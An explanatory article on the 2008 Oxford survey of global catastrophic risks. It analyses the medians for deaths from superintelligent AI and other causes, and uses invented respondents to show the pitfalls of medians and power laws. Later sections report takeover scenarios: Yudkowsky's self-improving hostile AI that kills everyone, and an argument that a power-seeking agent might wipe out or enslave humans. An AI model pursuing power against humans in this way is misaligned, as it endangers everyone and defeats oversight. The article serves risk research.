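# The 2008 Oxford survey on global catastrophic risks and its estimates of deaths from superintelligent AI

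## The Oxford conference and what is needed to read its survey

The Global Catastrophic Risks Survey was an informal poll of attendees at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The organisers asked for a best guess at the chance that each of eight risks, among them war, pandemics, nanotechnology and superintelligent artificial intelligence (AI), would cause a disaster before 2100. They asked about three levels of severity for each risk: at least one million people dead, at least one billion dead, and human extinction. For superintelligent AI, the median answers were 10%, 5% and 5% respectively, as Sandberg and Bostrom reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

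The Oxford survey is worth returning to mainly because it also covered disasters that most of humanity would survive, while polls about AI more often ask only about the worst outcome. Elicitation, the general term for getting probability estimates from people, ranges from conference questionnaires to tournaments that run for months. The Oxford survey was at the informal end of that range, and Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take its results "with a grain of salt".

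### The conference and its host

The conference ran from 17 to 20 July at the Saïd Business School. It was hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005, initially for three years. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts three salaried researchers in those early years, excluding the director. Much of their work then concerned the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to improve abilities such as memory or attention.

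Sandberg recalls that AI was already among the risks that most worried the institute's staff in 2008, but it became central to their academic research only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014). At the time of the survey, therefore, even the people most interested in the risk from AI had published rather little on it. The institute later grew to about 40 staff, fell out with the Faculty of Philosophy that housed it, and closed on 16 April 2024.

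On the first evening, the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell gave a keynote lecture, followed by a wine reception to launch Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Oxford University Press had published the 576-page collection two weeks earlier, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's conference website. Contributors to the book gave fourteen of the twenty lectures after the keynote, so it is the best guide to the ideas discussed that week. The magazine *Reason* sent its science correspondent, Ronald Bailey, and the institute paid for his travel. His *Reason* article, *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, describes a small audience on the opening night and reports Bostrom's belief that this might be the first conference to cover the whole range of global catastrophic risks.

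The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference covered a wide range of risks. Its *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) include David Morrison on the search for dangerous near-Earth asteroids, which had by then found more than 80% of them, and John Oxford on the influenza pandemic of 1918. William Potter and Gary Ackerman spoke about terrorists stealing a nuclear weapon or building a crude one. Peter Taylor explained how insurers' computer models had made many extreme risks manageable, and why he expected the same models to fall short on newer threats such as biotechnology. Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg raised a problem with quoting very small probabilities. If a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a mistake, the one in a billion figure means very little.

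Four of the twenty lectures dealt with outer space and one with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave the AI lecture on the Sunday morning, shortly before Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix spoke on nanotechnology. The questionnaire, by contrast, had one line for AI, two for nanotechnology and none for asteroids or any other hazard from space.

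That choice affected the kind of answer people could give. Bostrom and Cirkovic write in their introduction that craters and telescope surveys constrain the odds of an asteroid impact fairly tightly, whereas for many other risks analysts have to rely on plausibility arguments, analogies and subjective judgement. They saw these risks as lying on a continuum and thought it a mistake to study only the tractable end. Superintelligent AI was at the other end, because there were no past cases to count.

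### Two technologies that did not exist

Sandberg and Bostrom do not define "superintelligent AI" in their report. Bostrom's 1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. Participants who knew Bostrom's work would probably have thought of this definition. Faulty hospital software would not meet it, however many patients the software killed.

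Yudkowsky's chapter in the conference book, as Bostrom and Cirkovic summarise it, describes superintelligence more mechanically, as a very powerful optimisation process that can steer the world, including people, towards whatever goals it has. The danger is that its designers might choose a goal that looks good but turns out to be terrible, or choose well but fail to build what they meant. Yudkowsky also thought that radical superintelligence could arrive very suddenly. Someone can agree and still think human-level AI is a century away, because the claim is about how quickly superhuman AI would follow it.

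The editors, Bostrom and Cirkovic, remark that several risks in a 2007 World Economic Forum survey were so poorly defined that the answers were hard to interpret, and they call clear definitions an essential first step. The same complaint applies to the AI line of the Oxford survey.

Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build objects molecule by molecule from a digital blueprint. K. Eric Drexler worked out the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. Ordinary nanotechnology, by contrast, uses large machines to make very small and fairly simple things, such as particles for sunscreen. In their chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Phoenix and Treder describe a "nanofactory" that might weigh a kilogram and make its own weight in products within hours. It could also make another nanofactory, so manufacturing capacity could double every few days. A product would then cost only as much as its blueprint,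 raw material and energy. Phoenix had estimated the energy at about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

This audience worried mainly about nanotech weapons. Phoenix and Treder thought it plausible that one briefcase of them could kill a large share of an unprotected stadium crowd, and according to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, they expected the technology within a couple of decades. Drexler had once feared that self-copying machines might escape by accident and consume the living world. Phoenix and Treder considered this accident scenario out of date because it assumed a design that engineers no longer had in mind, though they allowed that somebody might release such machines on purpose. The questionnaire therefore listed nanotech weapons and nanotech accidents separately.

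In 2008 neither technology existed, and Bostrom and Cirkovic put the present risk from both at virtually zero. A participant estimating the risk from either one had to guess whether anyone would build it before 2100 and what would happen if they did, then combine both guesses into one percentage, because the form had only one box for them.

### Thresholds and the severity ladder

A death-toll threshold is the minimum number of deaths specified in a survey question. Several rising thresholds for the same cause form a severity ladder. The Oxford survey's ladder consisted of one million deaths, one billion deaths and human extinction. An intermediate catastrophe is a disaster that passes a lower threshold but stops short of extinction. The influenza pandemic of 1918 is an example, since it killed at least 20 to 50 million people by the estimate in Bostrom and Cirkovic, which is more than one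 million but far less than one billion.

The gaps between these thresholds are very large. A billion people were about one in seven of those alive in 2008, and far more than either world war killed. The lowest threshold, a million deaths, may not even amount to a global catastrophe in the host's own terms. Bostrom and Cirkovic use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. They say that 10,000 deaths would be too few and 10 million would be enough, and they leave the range between, where the survey's million falls, undecided. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, states the rule more firmly than the editors did, as roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage.

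Insurers use an exceedance curve, which shows, for every size of loss, the chance that the actual loss will be larger. The answers to the three Oxford questions are in effect three points on such a curve. In a chapter of the conference book, Taylor warns that analysts who leave out their doubts about the model itself tend to underestimate extreme events at the far end of these curves, where the probabilities are lowest and the losses largest.

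The most severe outcome in the survey is extinction, which is a narrower term than existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe also includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For example, a world dictatorship that could never be overthrown, a possibility Bryan Caplan examines in the book, would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. The survey's categories would not include it because they count only deaths. People confused the two terms from the start. When Bostrom opened the conference by remarking that no existential catastrophe had yet happened, *Reason* explained to its readers that he meant humanity had so far escaped extinction.

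### Why the answers cannot rise

The three thresholds are nested, one inside another. Any event that kills everyone also kills at least a billion people, and any event that kills a billion also kills a million. The chance of the worse outcome is therefore part of the chance of the milder one:

P(extinction) ≤ P(at least a billion dead) ≤ P(at least a million dead)

A coherent person's probability estimates cannot rise as the death toll in question increases. Someone who gives a 3% chance of a pandemic killing at least a billion people and a 4% chance of the same pandemic causing extinction has made a mistake in logic. People do make this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. It means judging a vivid, specific event more likely than a broader event that contains it. Yudkowsky's other chapter in the book lists it among the biases that distort thinking about large risks.

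The difference between two answers also shows how likely a person thinks a disaster of intermediate size is. If a person gives 10% for a million deaths and 4% for a billion, the remaining 6% is the chance they give to a disaster that kills at least a million people but fewer than a billion. If the two answers are equal, the person gives no chance to a disaster in that range.

The nesting holds only if there are more than a billion people to kill. About 75,000 years ago the human population may have shrunk to roughly 4,000, according to one theory because of the eruption of the Toba volcano in Indonesia. That is perhaps the closest humanity has come to extinction, yet the eruption may have killed fewer than a million people because so few were alive. There will probably be enough people for the nesting to hold through 2100. Even the population of 2.5 billion that Tickell imagined in his keynote,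 after a fall in numbers by then, would be more than enough.

### Medians and conditional probabilities

Sandberg and Bostrom summarised each question by its median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. If five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5%, while the average is just over 21%. The median keeps one extreme answer from skewing the result, but it also hides that answer. In this example, the median would still be 5% if the highest answer were 12% instead of 90%.

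Medians also follow the nesting rule if the same people answer every question and each person's answers are coherent. At least half of them gave the median probability or less for a million deaths. Those people cannot have given a higher probability for a billion, so the median for a billion cannot be higher. This is not guaranteed when some people skip a question, because the two medians then come from different groups. Some participants did skip questions, but none of the published medians rises from one level of severity to the next.

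A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another occurs. Suppose someone assigns a 10% chance to a pandemic that kills at least a billion people and a 2% chance to one that kills everyone. Any pandemic that kills everyone also kills at least a billion, so the chance of extinction given a pandemic that kills at least a billion is 2% divided by 10%, or 20%.

It is tempting to do the same division with the medians of a group, and the result can mislead. Three invented respondents are enough to show how:

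| Respondent | At least a billion dead | Extinction | Extinction, given at least a billion dead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| Ben | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Carla | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| Median of the column | 10% | 4% | 10% |

Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths gives 40%. Nobody in the table holds that view, and the median of their conditional probabilities is 10%. The 40% figure combines different people's answers, because the median for a billion deaths is Ben's answer and the median for extinction is the answer Anna and Carla share. The distortion may or may not be smaller in a larger group, and checking would require both answers from each participant.

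## What the survey asked and what it found

Sandberg and Bostrom's report is five pages long, and most of its findings are in one table. Besides the three answers for each cause, participants estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause. The table of medians below keeps the original order, from the most likely cause of extinction to the least likely. Its second column shows which deaths each question counted.

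| Cause, before 2100 | Deaths counted | A million or more | A billion or more | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | "Number killed" | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | Total | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, civil wars included | Total | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | Single biggest event | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | Total | 30% | 10% | 1% |
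| Nanotech accident | Single biggest event | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | Single biggest event | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | Total | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | n/a | n/a | n/a | 19% |

AI's rank among the eight risks depends heavily on the death toll considered. Participants rated it the seventh most likely cause of a million deaths, ahead of only a nanotech accident, but tied with nanotech weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. They ranked natural pandemics second for a million deaths and second to last for extinction.

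### Running totals and single events

The AI row counts total deaths, as do the rows on wars, nuclear wars and nuclear terrorism. The rows on pandemics and nanotech accidents count only deaths in the single biggest event. (The row on nanotech weapons says only "number killed", which most people would probably read as a total.) Ten nuclear terrorist attacks that killed 100,000 people each would therefore reach the lowest threshold, but ten pandemics of the same size would not.

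This makes the rows harder to compare than they look. A million deaths from superintelligent AI could come from one disaster or from thousands of separate incidents over several decades. That total is easier to reach than a million deaths from a single nanotech accident, so part of the difference between the 10% estimate for AI and the 5% estimate for a nanotech accident may be due to the wording, though the counting rule hardly matters for extinction.

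The pandemic rows also have a wording problem. According to Reason, Bostrom said in his opening remarks to the conference that HIV/AIDS killed 3 million people a year. If HIV/AIDS counts as a natural pandemic, anyone who read the question literally should have put the chance of a million deaths close to 100%. The median was 60%, so most participants presumably had a new pandemic in mind.

"All wars" includes nuclear wars, so the medians for nuclear wars should be lower, and they are at every threshold. But the median for extinction is higher for nanotech weapons (5%) than for all wars (4%), even though war is the most obvious use for weapons. Participants may have been thinking of terrorists, or they may have taken "wars" to mean familiar kinds of war. The two medians may also come from slightly different groups of people, since some participants skipped questions.

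It is also unclear which deaths count as "killed". Sandberg remarks in his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), written four days after the conference, that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from famine after failed crops rather than from the bombs, and that many disasters kill more people through the chaos afterwards than directly. Participants who included such deaths would have good reason to give higher answers.

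The AI row is also restricted to superintelligent AI. If terrorists designed a virus with the help of a weaker AI system, the deaths would belong in the row for engineered pandemics, and deaths from a nuclear war set off by faulty software would belong in the row for nuclear wars. Deaths from a collapse of power grids run by ordinary AI would have no row. A participant could therefore have written 10% and still thought there was a much higher chance that AI of some kind would kill a million people.

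Accounts differ on whether all the survey's questions had a deadline. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, including those from Oxford. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, quotes their appendix as stating that the questions about individual causes had no time frame. Aird thinks this is a mistake but is not certain. Sandberg and Bostrom's summary supports Aird, since they write that they asked about disasters "of different types before 2100". They did not reprint the questionnaire, however, so readers of their report cannot check its exact wording.

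### Do the extinction figures add up?

The eight medians for extinction add up to 17.58%, a little less than the 19% for extinction from all causes. Simple addition slightly overstates the total, because it counts twice those futures in which two separate causes would each have been enough. If the causes are independent, the correct method is to multiply the chances of surviving each one and subtract the result from 1:

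1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997) ≈ 0.164

That gives 16.4%, which is 2.6 percentage points below the stated total. The figures cannot show whether participants were nearly coherent but slightly too pessimistic about the total.

The eight listed causes overlap, and the more they overlap, the lower their combined risk. The estimate for all wars already includes nuclear wars, and leaving out the separate 1% for nuclear wars lowers the combined figure to about 15.6%. A superintelligent AI that killed everyone with an engineered virus might also appear in two rows.

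If the listed causes together carry a 16.4% risk, an independent risk of about 3% from everything else would bring the total to 19%. Some participants may well have allowed for such unlisted risks. Sandberg names the top existential concerns at the conference as bioweapons, nanoweapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning extinction events that nobody has thought of yet. He argued for taking these unknown events seriously because, if disasters are the reason we see no alien civilisations, those disasters must be very large, and hard to predict even for a civilisation that suspects they exist.

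The medians for each cause would not necessarily add up to the median total even if the list were complete and free of overlap. For example, if one person gives 10% to AI, another gives 10% to war, a third gives 10% to a pandemic, and all of them give zero to everything else, the median for every cause is 0% but the median total is 10%. If each person instead gives 10% to two of the three causes, with a different pair for each person, the three medians are 10% each and add up to 30%, although nobody's total is above 20%.

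Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying medians can mislead, just as dividing them can. Multiplying a group's median estimate of the chance that someone builds superintelligence by its median estimate of the chance that this would then cause extinction can give a figure quite different from the group's median answer to a direct question about extinction from superintelligence.

One person's answers are easier to check for consistency. Their estimate of the overall extinction risk must be at least as high as their highest estimate for any one cause. If they assign no risk to causes outside the list, it also cannot exceed the sum of their eight estimates. Applying this test to the Oxford survey would require each participant's full set of answers.

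### What Sandberg and Bostrom did not report

The report does not give the number of people who filled in the form or the share of attendees who did so. An appendix plots the individual answers as grey dots, shifted slightly so that they do not hide one another, but the only figures printed beside them are the medians. The number of respondents matters because one or two more people who worried about AI could have moved a median from 5% to 10% in a group of a dozen, but would have been much less likely to do so in a group of a hundred.

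Sandberg and Bostrom do not give the respondents' fields either, and the list of speakers doesn't reliably show them because the audience was broader. Wood (2008), for example, writes in *Rationally considering the end of the world* that he took time off from his job at the smartphone software company Symbian to attend.

It is also unclear when during the four days people filled in the form. Anyone who did so before Sunday had not yet heard the conference's only lecture on AI or the one on nanotechnology that followed it. The talks on asteroids, influenza and nuclear war had all taken place by Saturday evening.

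Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) gave much more detail about their next survey, a poll at another of the institute's conferences in January 2011, in *Machine Intelligence Survey*. They collected 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. Six respondents worked in philosophy, eight in computer science and engineering, and eight in AI and robotics. They also reprinted the questionnaire, which defined human-level machine intelligence as intelligence that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks.

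The most useful addition in 2011 was a question about timing. The median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. The 2008 survey didn't ask when either human-level or superintelligent AI would arrive, which makes its 5% estimate for extinction hard to interpret. A respondent could reach 5% by giving superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it did, or by giving it a 10% chance of arriving by then and a 50% chance of killing everyone.

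The 2011 figures cannot fill this gap because they come from a different group of people, at a conference on machine intelligence, and concern human-level AI, which is less advanced than superintelligence.

### Risks and advice that participants added

Participants could also add their own risks. Several named a totalitarian world government, disasters caused by climate change, or shortages of resources and ecological damage. Others suggested asteroid and comet impacts, genocide, electromagnetic pulses, physics experiments, contamination brought back by space probes, attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, and "degradation of quality assurance".

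Sandberg's account of the discussions suggests that many people at the conference would have given low figures to some of these risks. He writes that nobody there took physics disasters seriously, that threats from space seemed to be receding, and that climate change looked far milder than most of the other disasters discussed. But he thought global dictatorship should not be discounted, especially if disruptive new technologies appeared.

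The form also asked what participants would recommend to policymakers. Their suggestions on nuclear weapons were mostly similar. Several wanted disarmament, or at least arsenals too small to cause an existential catastrophe, and some also supported smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and better protection against accidental launch. For biotechnology, participants discussed global regulation and a scientific body modelled on the UN's climate panel.

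Participants were split on AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some advised governments not to fund these technologies at all. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the right people would control the technologies, understand their dangers and be able to use them against other catastrophic risks. Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many participants held each view or link the advice to the risk estimates. It is therefore unclear whether those who wanted a crash programme for AI gave it a lower chance of killing everyone, or just trusted their own side to build it more safely.

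### Thresholds passed since 2008

By December 2026, about a fifth of the time between the survey and 2100 has passed. In that time, wars and one of the two kinds of pandemic have each killed at least a million people, but none of the other risks in the survey has.

COVID-19 passed the survey's threshold of one million pandemic deaths about twelve years after the survey. *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026), from the World Health Organization (WHO), compares 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths with an estimated 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. Excess deaths are those above the number expected from earlier trends, including unreported COVID-19 deaths and indirect deaths, such as those of patients whose treatment the pandemic disrupted. Both counts are well above a million, but even the higher one is only about 2% of a billion.

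It is less clear which row COVID-19 belongs in, because scientists and governments still dispute whether the virus reached people from animals or escaped from a laboratory. If it came from animals, the event that participants gave a 60% chance has happened, and if researchers engineered it, the event they gave 30% has happened. Even proof of a leak might not settle the matter, since a natural virus that escaped from a laboratory would not fit neatly into either row. Combining medians gives only a rough figure, but if the two events are independent, 60% and 30% imply a 72% chance of at least one such pandemic before 2100.

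For comparison with the war threshold, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted about 244,600 deaths from organised violence in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). That total includes 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence against civilians and 14,500 from fighting between groups such as drug cartels, which are not war deaths in the ordinary sense. Without them, about 153,600 remain. *The Peace That Never Came*, an online analysis of the same programme's data, gives 276,893 battle deaths for 2022 and 128,439 for 2024.

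Those three years account for about 559,000 deaths. The other fourteen and a half years between the conference and the end of 2025 needed to average only about 30,000 deaths a year to bring the total to a million, and even 2019, a relatively quiet year, had 52,610. As Our World in Data's *Deaths in armed conflicts by region* (2026) explains, the programme counts only combatants and civilians who die in the fighting itself, so the true toll, including deaths from wartime hunger and disease, is higher.

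The participants deserve a little credit for this. Forecasting wars at 98% took little insight, since wars had killed millions of people in the century before the survey. The 60% for pandemics was a harder judgement, even though the conference included a lecture on the influenza pandemic of 1918. But a single outcome cannot show whether 60% was a better answer than 40% or 90%.

None of this transfers easily to the AI row, where participants had no past cases to work from. Beard and colleagues discuss methods that give more weight to experts with a good record, and they point out that nobody can measure an expert's skill at predicting catastrophes that have never happened. They suggest that success in predicting short-term AI milestones might be some guide, but they see no obvious way to find out how far it carries over to long-term predictions.

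The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is also weak evidence about the survey's estimates. Someone who gave a 10% chance of a million deaths from superintelligent AI by 2100, and spread the risk evenly over the period, would have expected only about a 2% chance of it happening by now. Someone who answered 50% would have expected about 13%. But hardly anyone at the conference would have spread the risk evenly. Sandberg wrote that the dangers from AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology were not yet large but were likely to grow, so most of the risk would fall in the decades still to come.

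## What the three thresholds implied about AI disasters

Dividing Sandberg and Bostrom's median for a higher death toll by their median for a lower one gives a rough idea of how likely participants thought a disaster was to grow from the lower toll to the higher. The table lists these conditional probabilities for all eight causes, ordered by the last column.

| Cause | A billion dead, given a million | Extinction, given a billion dead | Extinction, given a million dead |
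| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superintelligent AI | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Nanotech accident | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemic | 33% | 20% | 6.7% |
| All wars | 31% | 13% | 4.1% |
| Nuclear wars | 33% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 6.7% | 3% | 0.2% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.3% | 1% | 0.08% |

AI has the highest figure in every column. Its lead is small for the step from a million deaths to a billion and large for the step from a billion deaths to human extinction. For the full range, from a million deaths to extinction, AI's figure is 50%, which is two and a half times the figure for nanotech weapons and 600 times the figure for natural pandemics.

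The steps between the survey's thresholds roughly match a distinction that Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg draw in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* between how a catastrophe reaches global scale and how it then reaches everyone. They call the defence against global spread "response" and the defence against extinction "resilience". If 100% of AI disasters that killed a billion people went on to cause extinction, resilience would prevent extinction in none of them, compared with half of the billion-death disasters caused by nanotechnology and nine tenths of those caused by nuclear war.

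Naively subtracting the median estimates gives a 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a million people but fewer than a billion, and a 0% chance of one that kills a billion or more but leaves survivors. For all wars, the same subtraction gives a 26% chance of a disaster that kills a billion or more but leaves survivors.

### Five people who disagree with their own medians

The medians do not justify that reading. The five invented participants below have exactly the AI medians, and each of them is coherent.

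| Participant | A million or more | A billion or more | Extinction | A billion or more, with survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dev | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Elena | 8% | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Farid | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Grace | 40% | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Hugo | 60% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Median of the column | 10% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Average of the column | 24% | 13.8% | 4.7% | 9.1% |

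Only Farid thinks an AI disaster with a billion deaths would certainly kill everyone. The other four think some people might survive. On average, the five put the chance of a disaster with a billion deaths at about 9%. Dividing each person's extinction figure by their figure for a billion deaths gives a median of 25%.

A group with nearly the opposite beliefs can have the same medians. Suppose Farid keeps his answers, while the other four people answer 1%, 2%, 20% and 30%, each giving the same figure for all three thresholds. The medians are still 10%, 5% and 5%, but now four of the five expect any AI disaster that kills a million people to kill everyone.

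How many people must agree with Farid before the two medians can be equal? One is enough, however large the group, if the number of people is odd and everyone gives complete and coherent answers. Take 101 people whose median is 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction:

- The median is the 51st answer in order, so at least 51 people gave 5% or less for a billion deaths.
- For the same reason, at least 51 people gave 5% or more for extinction.
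- Since 51 + 51 = 102 and there are only 101 people, at least one person did both.
- That person cannot coherently give extinction a higher chance than a billion deaths, so both answers must be exactly 5%.

The other 100 people need not have given both outcomes the same figure. Fifty could have given less than 5% to both and fifty more than 5% to both, with any gap between each person's two answers. The argument works for any odd-sized group, with 51 replaced by just over half the group. In an even-sized group, where the median is the midpoint of the two middle answers, at least two people must each have given the same figure for both outcomes.

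Rounding further weakens the evidence from equal answers. Someone who thinks a billion deaths has a 7% chance and extinction a 3% chance might round both to 5%, even though they think a billion-death disaster would probably leave survivors. All three AI medians are multiples of five. Participants did use hundredths of a percent for extinction by natural pandemics and nuclear terrorism, so they could make finer distinctions, although 0.05% is also a round number.

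Averages can break the rule when people leave some answers blank. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, describe three judges who each give consistent answers but skip one of three questions. Their average answers put the chance of two events both happening at 20%, but the chance of one of those events at only 10%, which is impossible.

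Medians have the same weakness. If Farid lowers his extinction estimate to 2%, nobody in the table gives the same figure twice, and the median for extinction falls to 2%. But if Dev then leaves the extinction box blank because 0.1% seems too small to write down, the median of the four remaining answers is 5% again, halfway between Farid's 2% and Grace's 8%. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers and warned that some might have meant zero.

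Real surveys also show that similar medians can hide wide disagreement. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, researchers supposed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. The medians for five named scenarios all lay between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers varied greatly. Many of the researchers had strong and conflicting views, but a reader who saw only the medians might have thought they considered the scenarios about equally likely.

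Averages would have been more useful for this question because they can be subtracted. The average gap in the table, 9.1 points, is the average for a billion deaths minus the average for extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom could have printed two more numbers in each row to show how likely their participants thought it was that AI would kill at least a billion people but leave survivors. Averages give a lot of weight to extreme answers (Hugo accounts for about two thirds of the total gap), but here that weight is informative. Readers may be able to estimate the averages from the dots in the report's appendix, though the difference between them would be reliable only if the same people had answered both questions.

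### The case for all or nothing

Some participants may well have written the same figure twice on purpose. The best argument for doing so came from Yudkowsky's lecture on the last day of the conference. Ronald Bailey reported in Reason that Yudkowsky described an AI that could keep making itself more intelligent by reading and rewriting its own source code. Such an AI might run a million times faster than a human brain, and so do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

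Yudkowsky told the audience that there would be no final battle with a hostile AI, because it would kill everyone. "Failure kills you immediately," he said. He argued that people could not hide, since the AI could find them anywhere, and that they could not learn from the disaster, because they would have only one chance to build a friendly AI.

If he was right, the usual reasons why disasters leave survivors would not apply. Wars end when one side surrenders or both are exhausted, epidemics miss some remote communities, and engineers change the design after an industrial accident. An AI that gained nothing from a surrender, could reach every community and left no engineers alive would not stop at a billion deaths.

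In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky explains that this would require a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on whichever AI first passes some key threshold of intelligence. One candidate is the point at which each self-improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement. At an average of 0.9994 the process dies out, and at 1.0006 it keeps growing, like a nuclear chain reaction. The first AI past the threshold must also be able to wipe out humanity if hostile, or to protect humanity from later hostile AIs if friendly.

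Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but called this his current opinion and said that he could not calculate it precisely.

An AI able to kill people would also need a reason to do so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes one possible reason. A superintelligent agent that wanted power might find that the best way to get it was to wipe out or enslave humans, so that they could never threaten it. Extinction and enslavement would lead to very different answers to the Oxford questions, because enslavement might kill fewer than a million people.

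The all-or-nothing argument also only partly fits the AI row. The median for a million deaths was 10%, twice the median for a billion. Somebody who fully accepted the argument would give the same figure for all three outcomes, since they would expect a disaster that killed a million people to go on to kill everyone else.

A participant could reconcile the figures by imagining two kinds of future. Yudkowsky's chapter also considers worlds in which the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone, and a friendly majority of AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. In such a world, a hostile AI might kill millions before the others stopped it. Someone who gave 5% to that outcome and 5% to the first-mover disaster would write 10%, 5% and 5% for the three thresholds.

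This position is coherent and probably the best defence of the naive reading, but it depends on what counts as superintelligent, which the survey did not define. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI power. An AI that people could still stop might be too weak to count as superintelligent in the Oxford survey.

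### What a power law would predict

Another lecture at the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference gave participants a quite different way to think about the size of disasters. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spoke about types of disaster whose severity seems to follow a power law. The paper behind the lecture, Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, gives the formula:

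P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here S is the severity of a disaster, which can be measured in deaths, and s is a threshold. The constant k depends on how common such disasters are, and the exponent α on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. When α is high, nearly all of the disasters are small. Hanson cites published estimates of α of 1.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks, 0.41 for deaths in wars and earthquakes, and 0.26 for deaths from whooping cough and measles.

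With an exponent of 0.41, wars that kill at least ten million people are about 39% as common as wars that kill at least one million. Because the tenfold rise in deaths more than makes up for this fall in frequency, Hanson concludes that most of the expected deaths from war come from the very largest wars, which would kill a large share of humanity. Sandberg makes a similar point about "fat tail" disasters in his blog post on the conference, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* He adds that earthquakes probably have a natural limit because they are local, whereas wars and mass killings by governments could in principle grow to include everyone.

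At Hanson's exponent for wars, events that kill at least a million people should be about 17 times as common as those that kill at least a billion, a thousandfold difference in deaths. The participants' median estimate for an AI disaster with at least a billion deaths was 5%. If such disasters occur independently, a 5% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of 0.051 per period. If AI disasters also followed the same law as wars, the average for at least a million deaths would be 17 times higher, or 0.87. That implies a 58% chance of at least one such disaster, compared with the participants' median of 10%.

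The law comes much closer to the estimates for wars. Participants gave a 98% chance of a million deaths, from which the law would imply about 21% for a billion, and they gave 30%. The comparison is rough because the survey asked about total deaths in all wars, while Hanson's exponent describes single wars.

Fitting the 10% and 5% medians for AI requires an exponent of about 0.10, lower than any estimate Hanson lists. By this measure, the AI medians look more like estimates for a supernova, which is Hanson's example of a disaster with a very low exponent, than for a war. A supernova that killed anybody on Earth would probably kill a great many people.

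The power law also has to stop somewhere, since a disaster cannot kill more people than there are. Hanson considers a hard cutoff and a soft one. Under a hard cutoff, survival depends almost entirely on the strength of the disaster, so an event only slightly stronger than one that kills most people kills everyone. Under a soft cutoff, people differ in how well they can resist, for example because some live far away, have stockpiles or are well defended, so only a much stronger event kills the last of them.

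The choice between these assumptions greatly changes the estimated risk of extinction. In Hanson's example, which is based on war deaths, the hard cutoff gives roughly a one in a thousand chance of extinction each year. The soft cutoff gives a one in 500,000 yearly chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people alive, which he assumes is too few for recovery.

A hard cutoff would also make the equal AI medians less surprising. The death toll rises only about sevenfold from a billion to extinction, compared with a thousandfold from a million to a billion. With an exponent of 0.10 and a hard cutoff, a 5% chance of a billion deaths implies about a 4% chance of extinction. A participant who rounded to the nearest 5% would write 10%, 5% and 5% without believing that any AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

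### Why an agent with a goal might not fit the law

Hanson used the power law as a reference case and called his analysis very crude. He noted that the exponents are known only for the range of sizes in the data, and that other researchers dispute whether power laws are the best description even within that range. No such data exist for AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects using past accidents that killed many people to estimate the chance of extinction from AI, because the events are too different.

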